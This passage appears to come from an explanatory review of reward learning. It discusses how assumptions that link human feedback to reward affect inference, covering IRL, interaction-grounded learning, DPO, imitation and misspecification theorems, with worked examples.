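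Suppose the training data include 100 people who got tea from a drinks machine, and 80 of them are known to prefer tea. If a preference for tea counts as +1 and a preference for coffee as −1, the average is 0.6. The network therefore learns to answer 0.6 whenever someone gets tea, without being told how often people press the wrong button. If the next machine has its labels swapped, most people who get tea from it wanted coffee. The right answer is then −0.6, but the network still answers 0.6. Watching more people use the new machine wouldn't correct this, because their button presses come without known rewards.

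The experiments show how well the method can work when the distribution does stay the same. In one task a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the recordings showed the arm only reaching towards the goal, as if pointing at it. On a scale where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means at the goal, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, robots trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitated the recordings scored 0 or less. In other recordings the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case for the mirror image of the goal. The network learned to correct this error, which was possible because the training data showed where the goals really were. A network trained on mirror-image reaching would therefore infer the wrong goal from someone who reached straight for a cup, and send the robot to the opposite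 side.

Schwarzer and colleagues also ran their method on the grid worlds of the planner experiment, where, for every demonstrator, it did at least as well as the planner trained on known rewards. Their method needs many labels for harder tasks. In the carrying task, when the recorded arm circled a wrong position, the method scored 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled situations per task, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 situations per task. The network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards in places the labels did not cover, which led the robot to go there.

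The rewards in these experiments were known because a programmer had written them into the simulator, but people's rewards aren't written down anywhere. A researcher can pay participants for each point they score, as in the tile game that Milli and Dragan analysed, but then the researcher knows the true reward only if the participants care more about the money than about, say, finishing early. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing rewards from preferences, sparse ratings or facial expressions, and list this as an open problem. Each of these is also feedback, so it needs its own assumption linking it to the true reward.

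So the method replaces an assumption about how people choose with the assumptions that the training rewards are right and that new people express their wishes the way the training people did. This can be worthwhile, because it is easier to investigate whether paid volunteers behave like the owner of the drinks robot than to investigate how people plan.

### Signals that nobody has explained

A learner could also work out which reactions mean approval without being given known rewards. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's nerve signals and a smart speaker whose owner has idiosyncratic ways of sounding annoyed. In each round, the learner sees a context x, takes an action a and receives a signal y, but never sees the reward r, which is either 0 or 1. It has to learn both a good policy and a decoder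 ψ that estimates the reward from each signal.

Their main assumption is conditional independence:

P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | r)

The signal depends on the context and the action only through whether the user was satisfied. For example, an owner who whistles when pleased whistles the same way for tea and coffee, in the morning and the evening.

Suppose the drinks robot brings tea or coffee, and the owner whistles or hums in reply. She wants tea in the morning and coffee in the evening, and she whistles when she is pleased. The robot doesn't know which drink she wants at which time, or that whistling means she is pleased.

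| Time | Drink | Sound | Reward if whistling means good | Reward if humming means good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Tea | Whistle | 1 | 0 |
| Morning | Coffee | Hum | 0 | 1 |
| Evening | Tea | Hum | 0 | 1 |
| Evening | Coffee | Whistle | 1 | 0 |

Both readings satisfy conditional independence and fit every observation, and more rounds would only repeat the same four rows. Under the first reading, the robot should bring tea in the morning and coffee in the evening. Under the second, it should do the reverse, and it would then hear only humming, which it would interpret as constant approval.

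Xie and colleagues break the symmetry with a policy that somebody knows to be bad. The learner looks for the policy and decoder that together beat this bad policy by as much as possible. Let V(π) be the true average reward of a policy and V(π, ψ) its average reward according to the decoder. Conditional independence gives

V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) · Δψ,

where Δψ is the decoder's average output when the user is satisfied minus its average output when the user isn't. The product is large if the policy is good and the decoder is right. It is also positive if the policy is worse than π_bad and the decoder is upside down, because both factors are then negative. In the example, the correct reading scores 1 − V(π_bad) and the reversed reading scores V(π_bad), so the correct one wins only if the bad policy satisfies the owner less than half the time.

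Bringing a drink at random can't distinguish the two readings, because it is right half the time and both readings score 0.5. But suppose the designer knows that an old factory setting, which brings a random drink in the morning and tea in the evening, usually disappoints this owner. That setting is right a quarter of the time, so the correct reading scores 0.75 and the reversed one 0.25. The designer's knowledge is about what the owner wants, and the robot could not have learned it from the whistling.

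This knowledge is easy to overlook when there are many actions, because acting at random then usually does badly enough for the method to work. Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The learner named the digit in an image and was then shown a one if it was right or a zero if it was wrong, also as an image, without being told which meant which. After 60,000 rounds of random guesses, it named 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner that saw the true rewards. A random guess among ten digits is right a tenth of the time, so random guessing scored about 0.1 under the correct reading of the feedback and 0.9 under the reverse. If the user had wanted wrong answers, random guessing would have satisfied the user nine times in ten, and the method would have learned the opposite of what the user wanted.

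Grouping the signals by appearance is no substitute for the assumption. In another construction, one digit means "right" and the other nine mean "wrong". If the learner guesses at random, each digit appears equally often, whichever one means "right", so the learner cannot identify that digit from the signals alone.

### When the signal also depends on the action

Conditional independence fails in some of the applications that motivated the method. If a computer displays its guess of the number a person is imagining, the person's brain activity reflects both the number on the screen and whether it is correct. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, therefore weaken the assumption to

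P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | a, r).

The signal may now depend on the action in any way, but it still can't depend on the context except through the reward.

Their algorithm treats each action separately. For example, across all the rounds in which the computer displayed a 7, the algorithm looks for a prediction from the context and a decoding of the signal that vary together as closely as possible. Only the reward connects the two, so a pair that agrees well must be tracking either the reward or its exact opposite. Each action's decoding could therefore be reversed, which gives eight possible combinations when there are three numbers. To choose among them, the researchers need a baseline policy for each action, and they must know whether its success rate with that action is above or below one half. Knowing only that a policy is either always right or always wrong is not enough.

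The learner provably needs some knowledge of how feedback relates to the reward. For every environment, there is another in which all the rewards and the meaning of every signal are reversed, and the two produce identical data. Even a signal that perfectly determines the reward can be useless, because it may only repeat the context and action, which the learner already knows.

In a simulation of the brain experiment with three numbers, the new method guessed correctly 89% of the time at the lowest noise level and 64% at the highest, while the 2021 method stayed at chance. However, the new method needs a lot of data. Across 271 classification datasets in which the signal included the action, it reached 36% accuracy, compared with 58% for a learner that saw the rewards. On the 83 largest datasets it reached 50%, again compared with 58%.

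### Feedback in words

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that acts, reads a comment and never sees its reward. Although a language model can already recognize "well done" as praise, they state that learning is provably impossible without a connection between the comments and the reward, and they make three assumptions to provide one.

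The learner considers hypotheses written in text, such as "the user enjoys fantasy films made in this century". It has access to the reward each hypothesis implies for each action, and to a verifier that checks whether a comment on an action contradicts a hypothesis. The comments are unbiased, meaning that on average no hypothesis fits them better than the true one. The algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that fit the comments badly. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them.

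When these assumptions hold, feedback in words can give the learner far more information than a number. Suppose the learner must find a hidden chain of five reasoning steps, with ten options for each step. If it is told only whether the whole chain is right, the difficulty scales with the number of possible chains, which is 10⁵, or 100,000. If each comment identifies the first wrong step, the difficulty scales with 10 × 5, or 50, and if the comment also corrects that step, it scales with 5. In trials with the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a language model that followed HELiX collected more reward than one that simply reasoned before each move.

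In those trials, the language model proposed the hypotheses, screened out the ones that clashed with the comments, and scored the actions. Its knowledge of what comments mean came from its training text, which is a sensible source because it records how a great many people use words like "good". But that knowledge is still a linking assumption, and nobody has written it down. If a user says "great choice" sarcastically and the model takes it literally, the verifier counts the remark against the true hypothesis, and more such remarks increase the error.

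### Training on comparisons without a reward model

One could object that learning a reward is unnecessary. People ultimately want a system that behaves well, and many developers of language models now train on comparisons without first fitting a reward function. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

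DPO starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is a policy π that earns a high reward without straying far from the original model π_ref. For a prompt x and replies y, π should maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where λ sets the penalty for straying. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

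r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

Z(x) would be very expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Writing h(y) for λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), we get

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h(y₁) − h(y₂)))).

DPO adjusts π directly to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. Rafailov and colleagues call h an implicit reward. DPO still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption, but in its loss rather than in a separate reward model.

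Changing the assumption changes the resulting policy, even when the labels stay the same and the developers never fit a reward model. Suppose raters prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time. These are the only two replies, the original model gives them equal probability, and λ is 0.5. Under the standard formula, A is worth 1 unit more than B, so the trained model gives A with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the raters are twice as sensitive to quality as the formula assumes, A is worth only half a unit more, and the model should give A 73% of the time. If the raters misread the instructions and marked the worse reply, the model should give A 12% of the time.

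Researchers can also build a different assumption into such a loss. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) use the regret model, which assumes that people judge a segment by how good its decisions were. For a policy that is optimal with an entropy bonus of weight λ, the advantage of an action is λ log π(a | s). They replace the sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the sum of these terms over a segment, and train the policy on the result. Action probabilities must add up to 1, so the stray constant that affects the summed-reward model can't arise. They prove that this method finds the optimal policy from unlimited labels, provided that people do judge by regret.

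DPO's derivation also assumes that π can give any probability to any reply, an assumption two-stage RLHF does not need in the same way. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible replies. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case with three replies worth 1, 2 and 0, and a model whose single parameter can raise the first reply's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies, DPO raises the first reply's probability to match them and ends up favouring it over the second, the best of the three. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

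### Copying the demonstrator

Imitation learns from demonstrations without first learning a reward, as DPO does from comparisons. But an imitator also copies the demonstrator's mistakes, so using it to act on the demonstrator's behalf assumes that the demonstrator already acts well. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the quality of the demonstrations limits how well the imitator can perform, and that most of the literature implicitly assumes optimal or near-optimal demonstrators.

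Recent work tries to raise this limit by identifying the good demonstrators. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that each demonstrator mixes a good way of behaving with a bad one, and that demonstrators differ only in the proportions. Their algorithm learns to guess which demonstrator produced each action, uses these guesses to score how likely each action is to be good, re-estimates each demonstrator's skill from the scores, and repeats. A robot then practises with the scores as its reward.

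Suppose the owner of the flat goes round the rug on 80% of trips and her flatmate on 30%. If going round is the good behaviour, their skills are 0.8 and 0.3. If crossing is the good behaviour, their skills are 0.2 and 0.7. Both explanations fit the recorded trips equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by asking an expert about at least one recorded action. They can't assume that the more common behaviour is the good one, because they want the method to work even when every demonstrator is poor. In one set of experiments, the demonstrators acted well only 5 to 15% of the time, and the method still performed about as well as methods trained on the good demonstrations alone.

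The expert's answer determines which behaviour is good, but the mixture is still an assumption. It allows only one good way of behaving, the same for everyone. If the flatmate crosses the rug because he is in a hurry and doesn't mind a stain, the method will treat his different preferences as a lack of skill.

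## What a wrong assumption costs and how to choose one

A learner that mistakes the flatmate's hurry for a lack of skill may still fit every recorded trip across the room. The mistake then appears only in the learned reward function, which nobody can compare with the true one. So it matters how far a wrong linking assumption can move the learned reward from r*, and whether some wrong assumptions are harmless.

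### A perfect fit with the wrong planner

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this question with two planners. The person really turns wishes into behaviour by a planner g, while the learner assumes a planner f. The learner observes the policy g(r*) and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward function r̂ for which

f(r̂) = g(r*).

If f and g differ, the assumption is misspecified, but the equation still holds exactly, so r̂ explains the data perfectly. For example, if a drinks machine has its labels swapped, g maps wanting coffee to pressing the button labelled tea. A learner whose f assumes the labels are correct infers that the person wants tea.

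To measure how wrong r̂ is, we need a distance between reward functions. Comparing them number by number works badly because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the best behaviour the same, while 0.001r and −0.001r have almost the same numbers but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate (2024) use a distance that first removes all differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, then scales both reward functions to the same size. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks some policies above others is at distance 0.5 from one that ranks all policies equally.

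They call f ε-robust to g if f(r₁) = g(r₂) always implies that r₁ and r₂ are within ε of each other. A learner that assumes f then ends up within ε of the true reward, whatever the person wants. The definition also requires that the learner end up within ε when f is correct, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can.

Under some assumptions, feedback leaves undetermined only differences between reward functions that don't affect the ranking of policies. For these assumptions, Skalse and Abate prove that an assumed model f is ε-robust to the true model g exactly when g(r) = f(t(r)) for some map t that moves no reward function by more than ε. A wrong assumption is therefore safe only if people behave exactly as it predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function.

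### Which mistakes the usual assumptions survive

The 2022 paper applies a stricter standard to three common readings of demonstrations. It examines when r̂ has exactly the same best policies as r*, or the same ranking of all policies, in the environment where the person acted.

| The learner assumes the person is | The best policies come out right if the person really | The whole ranking comes out right if the person really |
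|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes, and the best actions most often | is Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Optimal with an entropy bonus | (no simple description known) | has an entropy bonus with a different weight λ |
| Optimal | is optimal | (no guarantee, even if the person is optimal) |

Assuming Boltzmann rationality can still work when a person's mistakes don't fit its exact formula. The mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. Someone who gives in to the doughnut shop on most days or usually misreads the labels doesn't meet that condition.

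Mistaking one noisy model for the other can also make a learner infer the wrong reward. The Boltzmann-rational person in these theorems values an action by what it would lead to if all later choices were optimal. A person with an entropy bonus also counts the bonus from later choices. Suppose a kiosk sells only tea, worth 1 point, and a café sells ten drinks, each worth half a point. With λ = 1, a person with an entropy bonus goes to the café about six times out of seven, because the odds are 10e^0.5 to e. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that each of the café's drinks is worth about 1.8 points more than the tea, when each is worth half a point less.

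A wrong noise level does less damage. If a person has sensitivity β and the learner assumes β′, multiplying all the rewards by β/β′ reproduces the person's choices exactly, and this rescaling doesn't change which of two policies is better. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a method that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. If the assumed noise level is wrong, its bounds on performance in other environments still hold, but with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

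In the rug example, the choice of λ did change the better route in the room where the way round takes eight steps, because the learner already knew that each step loses 1 point. Suppose instead that the learner infers the loss per step as well, from trips in several rooms, and assumes that λ is 1 when it is really 2 and the rug penalty is 2.10. It would then halve both numbers, to 0.5 for a step and 1.05 for the rug, and would still choose the way round. Knowing part of the reward function usually helps, but here it prevented this harmless rescaling and put the whole error into the rug penalty.

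### When nearly right is not near enough

Skalse and Abate also proved in 2022 that a learner with the wrong discount factor, or the wrong probabilities for what each action leads to, isn't guaranteed to find the best policies. Their 2024 paper shows that, contrary to what they had supposed, nearly correct values don't guarantee nearly correct results. For all three standard assumptions, and for almost any other sensible one, a learner with either error is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, no matter how small the error is.

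A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an assistant to skip a task that is worth doing. Suppose a task takes 90 points of effort now and brings a result worth 101 points one step later. With the person's discount factor of 0.9, the task is worth 0.9 × 101 − 90 = 0.9 points to her, and with β = 1 she does it 71% of the time. A learner that is given the effort but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 solves 0.91x − 90 = 0.9 and gets x = 99.9 for the result, about 1% too low. If an assistant later uses this estimate with her real discount factor, it values the task at 0.9 × 99.9 − 90 = −0.1 points and leaves it undone.

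The error matters because the decision depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Reward functions can contain such near-cancellations on any scale. For any function Φ of the situation, adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′ changes none of the choices of a person with discount factor γ. It works like a series of advances and repayments. With a slightly different discount factor they no longer cancel, and since Φ can be as large as we like, what is left over can outweigh everything the person cares about. Probabilities behave similarly. A bet that wins or loses 100 points is worth nothing at even odds but 2 points at 51 to 49.

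Another theorem in the 2024 paper covers planners that change the policy only gradually as the reward changes, as the Boltzmann and entropy models do. With such a planner, even a tiny error in the policy can lead to a reward function with nearly the opposite ranking. The error could come from a slightly wrong planner or from too few observations. For example, a person with β = 1 picks tea 50.25% of the time if she values it 0.01 points above coffee, and 49.75% of the time if she values it 0.01 points below. A bias of half a percentage point towards the left-hand button would be enough to confuse the two preferences.

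That often does little harm, because someone who is nearly indifferent loses little by getting the other drink. It is serious when the person is very erratic, because their strong preferences then also have only a faint effect on their behaviour. These are also worst cases over all reward functions, and Skalse and Abate point out that restricting which reward functions the learner considers can rule out the bad examples. For instance, if the learner knows that only one particular kind of step carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

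### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask when a better model of the person leads to a better estimate of the reward. They describe the reward by one or more parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most likely. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the real probability to the assumed one, averaged over the person's choices.

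Hong and colleagues also start with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person who is as close as we like to the assumed model, yet the learner's squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is almost 0 they hugely overrate a tiny range of high numbers. If the one recorded choice lies in that range, the learner infers a θ near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. The range is also so narrow that the person would hardly ever pick a number from it.

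Their good news depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as θ increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. Raising the reward for chocolate, for example, shouldn't make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this condition, with a constant c for how strongly it holds,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

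Halving the error in the model then halves the bound on the error in the reward. But natural problems can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6.

They also bound the KL divergence for particular biases. For a person who uses the discount factor γ* when the learner assumes γ̃, it is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

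With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. A learner that guessed that all five actions were equally likely would never have a divergence above 1.6, so the bound is far too loose to be reassuring in a real case.

In experiments on small grids, simulated people could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or take a dangerous path to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated the risk of slipping and others were short-sighted, but the learner assumed neither bias. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

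Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. People tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumes skilled flying may infer the wrong location for the pad. The researchers trained an imitation of the ten players and mixed it into the learner's model in growing proportions. The closer the model came to the imitation, the smaller the error in the learner's estimate of the pad's position.

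This is encouraging, but the learner had to find only one number. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and that their distance between parameters can be small even when two reward functions have opposite rankings. I think both sets of results can be right, since varying a single unknown number can't produce the huge cancelling rewards that the pessimistic theorems require. A designer who knows nearly everything about the task can use a rougher model of the person than one who knows almost nothing.

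Even a rough model should capture the kind of mistake a person makes. In simulations on random environments and a driving task, *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners given a correct model of a person's irrationality with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only four steps ahead and went to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward couldn't be much worse than the distant one.

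### Stronger assumptions and hidden errors

A designer can reduce the risk of misspecification by assuming less, but then more reward functions fit the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli discuss this trade-off in the first version of their paper. A stronger assumption shrinks the feasible set and the worst-case error that the learner can calculate from it. But r* is then more likely to lie outside the set, which causes an error that the learner can't calculate.

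The owner who goes round the rug and the flatmate who crosses it illustrate the trade-off. A learner that assumes the flatmate loses at most 1 point by crossing puts the rug penalty p between 1 and 1.5. Another allows a loss of up to 3 points, which raises the upper limit to 2.5. Suppose the true penalty is 2.2 and each learner guesses the middle of its range.

| Assumed limit on the flatmate's loss | Range for p | Guess | Largest error the learner expects | Actual error |
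|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 3 points | 1 to 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The stronger assumption promises three times the accuracy and delivers less than half of it.

Lazzati and Metelli judge whether an assumption is adequate by what the reward will be used for. The designer decides how large an error is acceptable for that application, then calculates the smallest worst-case error achievable with the data and the assumption. If that error is too large, the best remedy is to collect more feedback. Failing that, the designer can try a stronger assumption that still seems realistic. If no realistic assumption reduces the error enough, the data aren't sufficient for that application.

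By this test, the weaker assumption about the flatmate may already be good enough. In the first room, where the way round takes six steps, the robot only needs to know that p is at least 1. In the room where the way round takes eight steps, a range of 1 to 2.5 doesn't determine which route is better, but crossing can lose at most 1 point compared with going round. An owner who accepts that loss gains nothing from the stronger assumption. However, the test doesn't measure how realistic an assumption is, so that remains a matter of judgement.

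### Choosing for the worst case

Once the designer has settled on an assumption, the learner still has to choose something from what the feasible set allows. Many methods pick any reward function that fits and treat it as the truth. In the revised paper, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the x that minimises

max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x),

where x is whatever the application needs, such as a policy or a prediction, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward.

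For the late driver, x is the predicted speed on a day with time to spare. The two feasible rewards predict 50 and 100 km/h, so the choice is the midpoint, 75 km/h. This halves the worst error, the largest reduction the approach can achieve when the loss behaves like an ordinary distance.

When the application is planning, a robot can do better by considering all the feasible reward functions than by adopting one. Suppose one feasible reward function values tea and coffee equally and water at nothing, and the other values coffee and water equally and tea at nothing. A robot that adopts the first may serve tea, which is worthless if the second is true. A robot that considers both can serve coffee, which is a best choice under either.

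The right choice also depends on the application. For a pedestrian deciding whether it is safe to cross, underestimating the speed is worse than overestimating it. If underestimates count three times as much, the best prediction rises from 75 to 87.5 km/h. A single learned reward therefore can't be the best choice for every use.

Predicting 75 guarantees an error of 25 km/h, since the driver will do either 50 or 100. If nine out of ten such drivers slow down when they have time, predicting 50 is wrong by only 5 km/h on average. Lazzati and Metelli minimize the worst-case error because their framework has no prior over rewards, but someone with good evidence about drivers should use it.

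They tested the method in a simulation of a three-lane road with a ball worth 0.7 points, a square worth 0.1 and a triangle worth 0.2. The learner had to estimate how much better it is to keep steering left than to keep steering right. The true difference was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, any value from −0.62 to 1.02 was still possible, so the learner chose the midpoint, 0.2. Its worst possible error was 0.82, compared with 1.64 for a reward picked arbitrarily from the feasible set.

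The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't determine which way of steering was better. The learned reward function also gave the square 0.48 points instead of 0.1, which would matter in any application where the square counted for more.

All six pieces of feedback agreed with the true reward by construction. The limit of 0.82 holds only if the linking assumptions are true. If one comparison had been mislabeled, the true difference could have been outside the range, and the calculation would not have shown the error.

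### Testing an assumption

The most common test, predicting behaviour that the learner hasn't seen, can show that an assumption is wrong. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human demonstrations differ detectably from those the standard models generate, so those models fail the test in at least some tasks.

Combining data from different situations makes the test harder to pass. The learner that knew each step loses 1 point, and assumed λ = 1 when the truth was 2, infers a rug penalty of 1.55 from the first room. In the room where the way round takes ten steps, the owner crosses about 71% of the time, and the same calculation gives 2.55. The assumption fits the data from either room perfectly on its own, but the two penalties can't both be right, so something in the assumption must be wrong.

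Passing the test proves much less, because a reversed planner paired with the reversed reward also passes. The problem also arises in practice. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the network that best predicted behaviour recovered almost none of the reward.

Even when the assumption is true, a learned reward that works in familiar environments may not work in new ones. Villin and colleagues simulated experts who followed the assumed model exactly and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.18 after 100 demonstrations in a single environment, compared with 0.03 when the learner had chosen among ten very different environments.

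Tests with known rewards check whether a method infers the right reward. In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew where the pad was, so they could see whether the learner had found it. A company that wants to learn from drivers could ask some of them to drive to a given place as quickly as possible, then check whether its method infers that they wanted speed. Such a test can reveal that the inferred reward has the wrong sign, which checking the method's predictions can't. But people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals, and they may not fully adopt an assigned one.

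Asking people what they wish for is cheaper than assigning them wishes and watching what they do, and it also works for wishes that nobody can assign. Their answers need a linking assumption too, but people probably misdescribe their wishes in different ways than they fail to act on them. Agreement between what they say and what they do is therefore better evidence than more answers alone or more observed behavior alone.

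Disagreement is also useful. Suppose the owner says she would go round the rug even where that takes eight steps, which implies a penalty of at least 2. This contradicts the assumption that her flatmate loses at most 1 point by crossing, which put the penalty at 1.5 or less. Her answer fits the 3-point limit and narrows the penalty to between 2 and 2.5. The contradiction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The owner may be exaggerating, the flatmate may be more careless than the learner assumed, or he may not mind stains, and someone could ask him.
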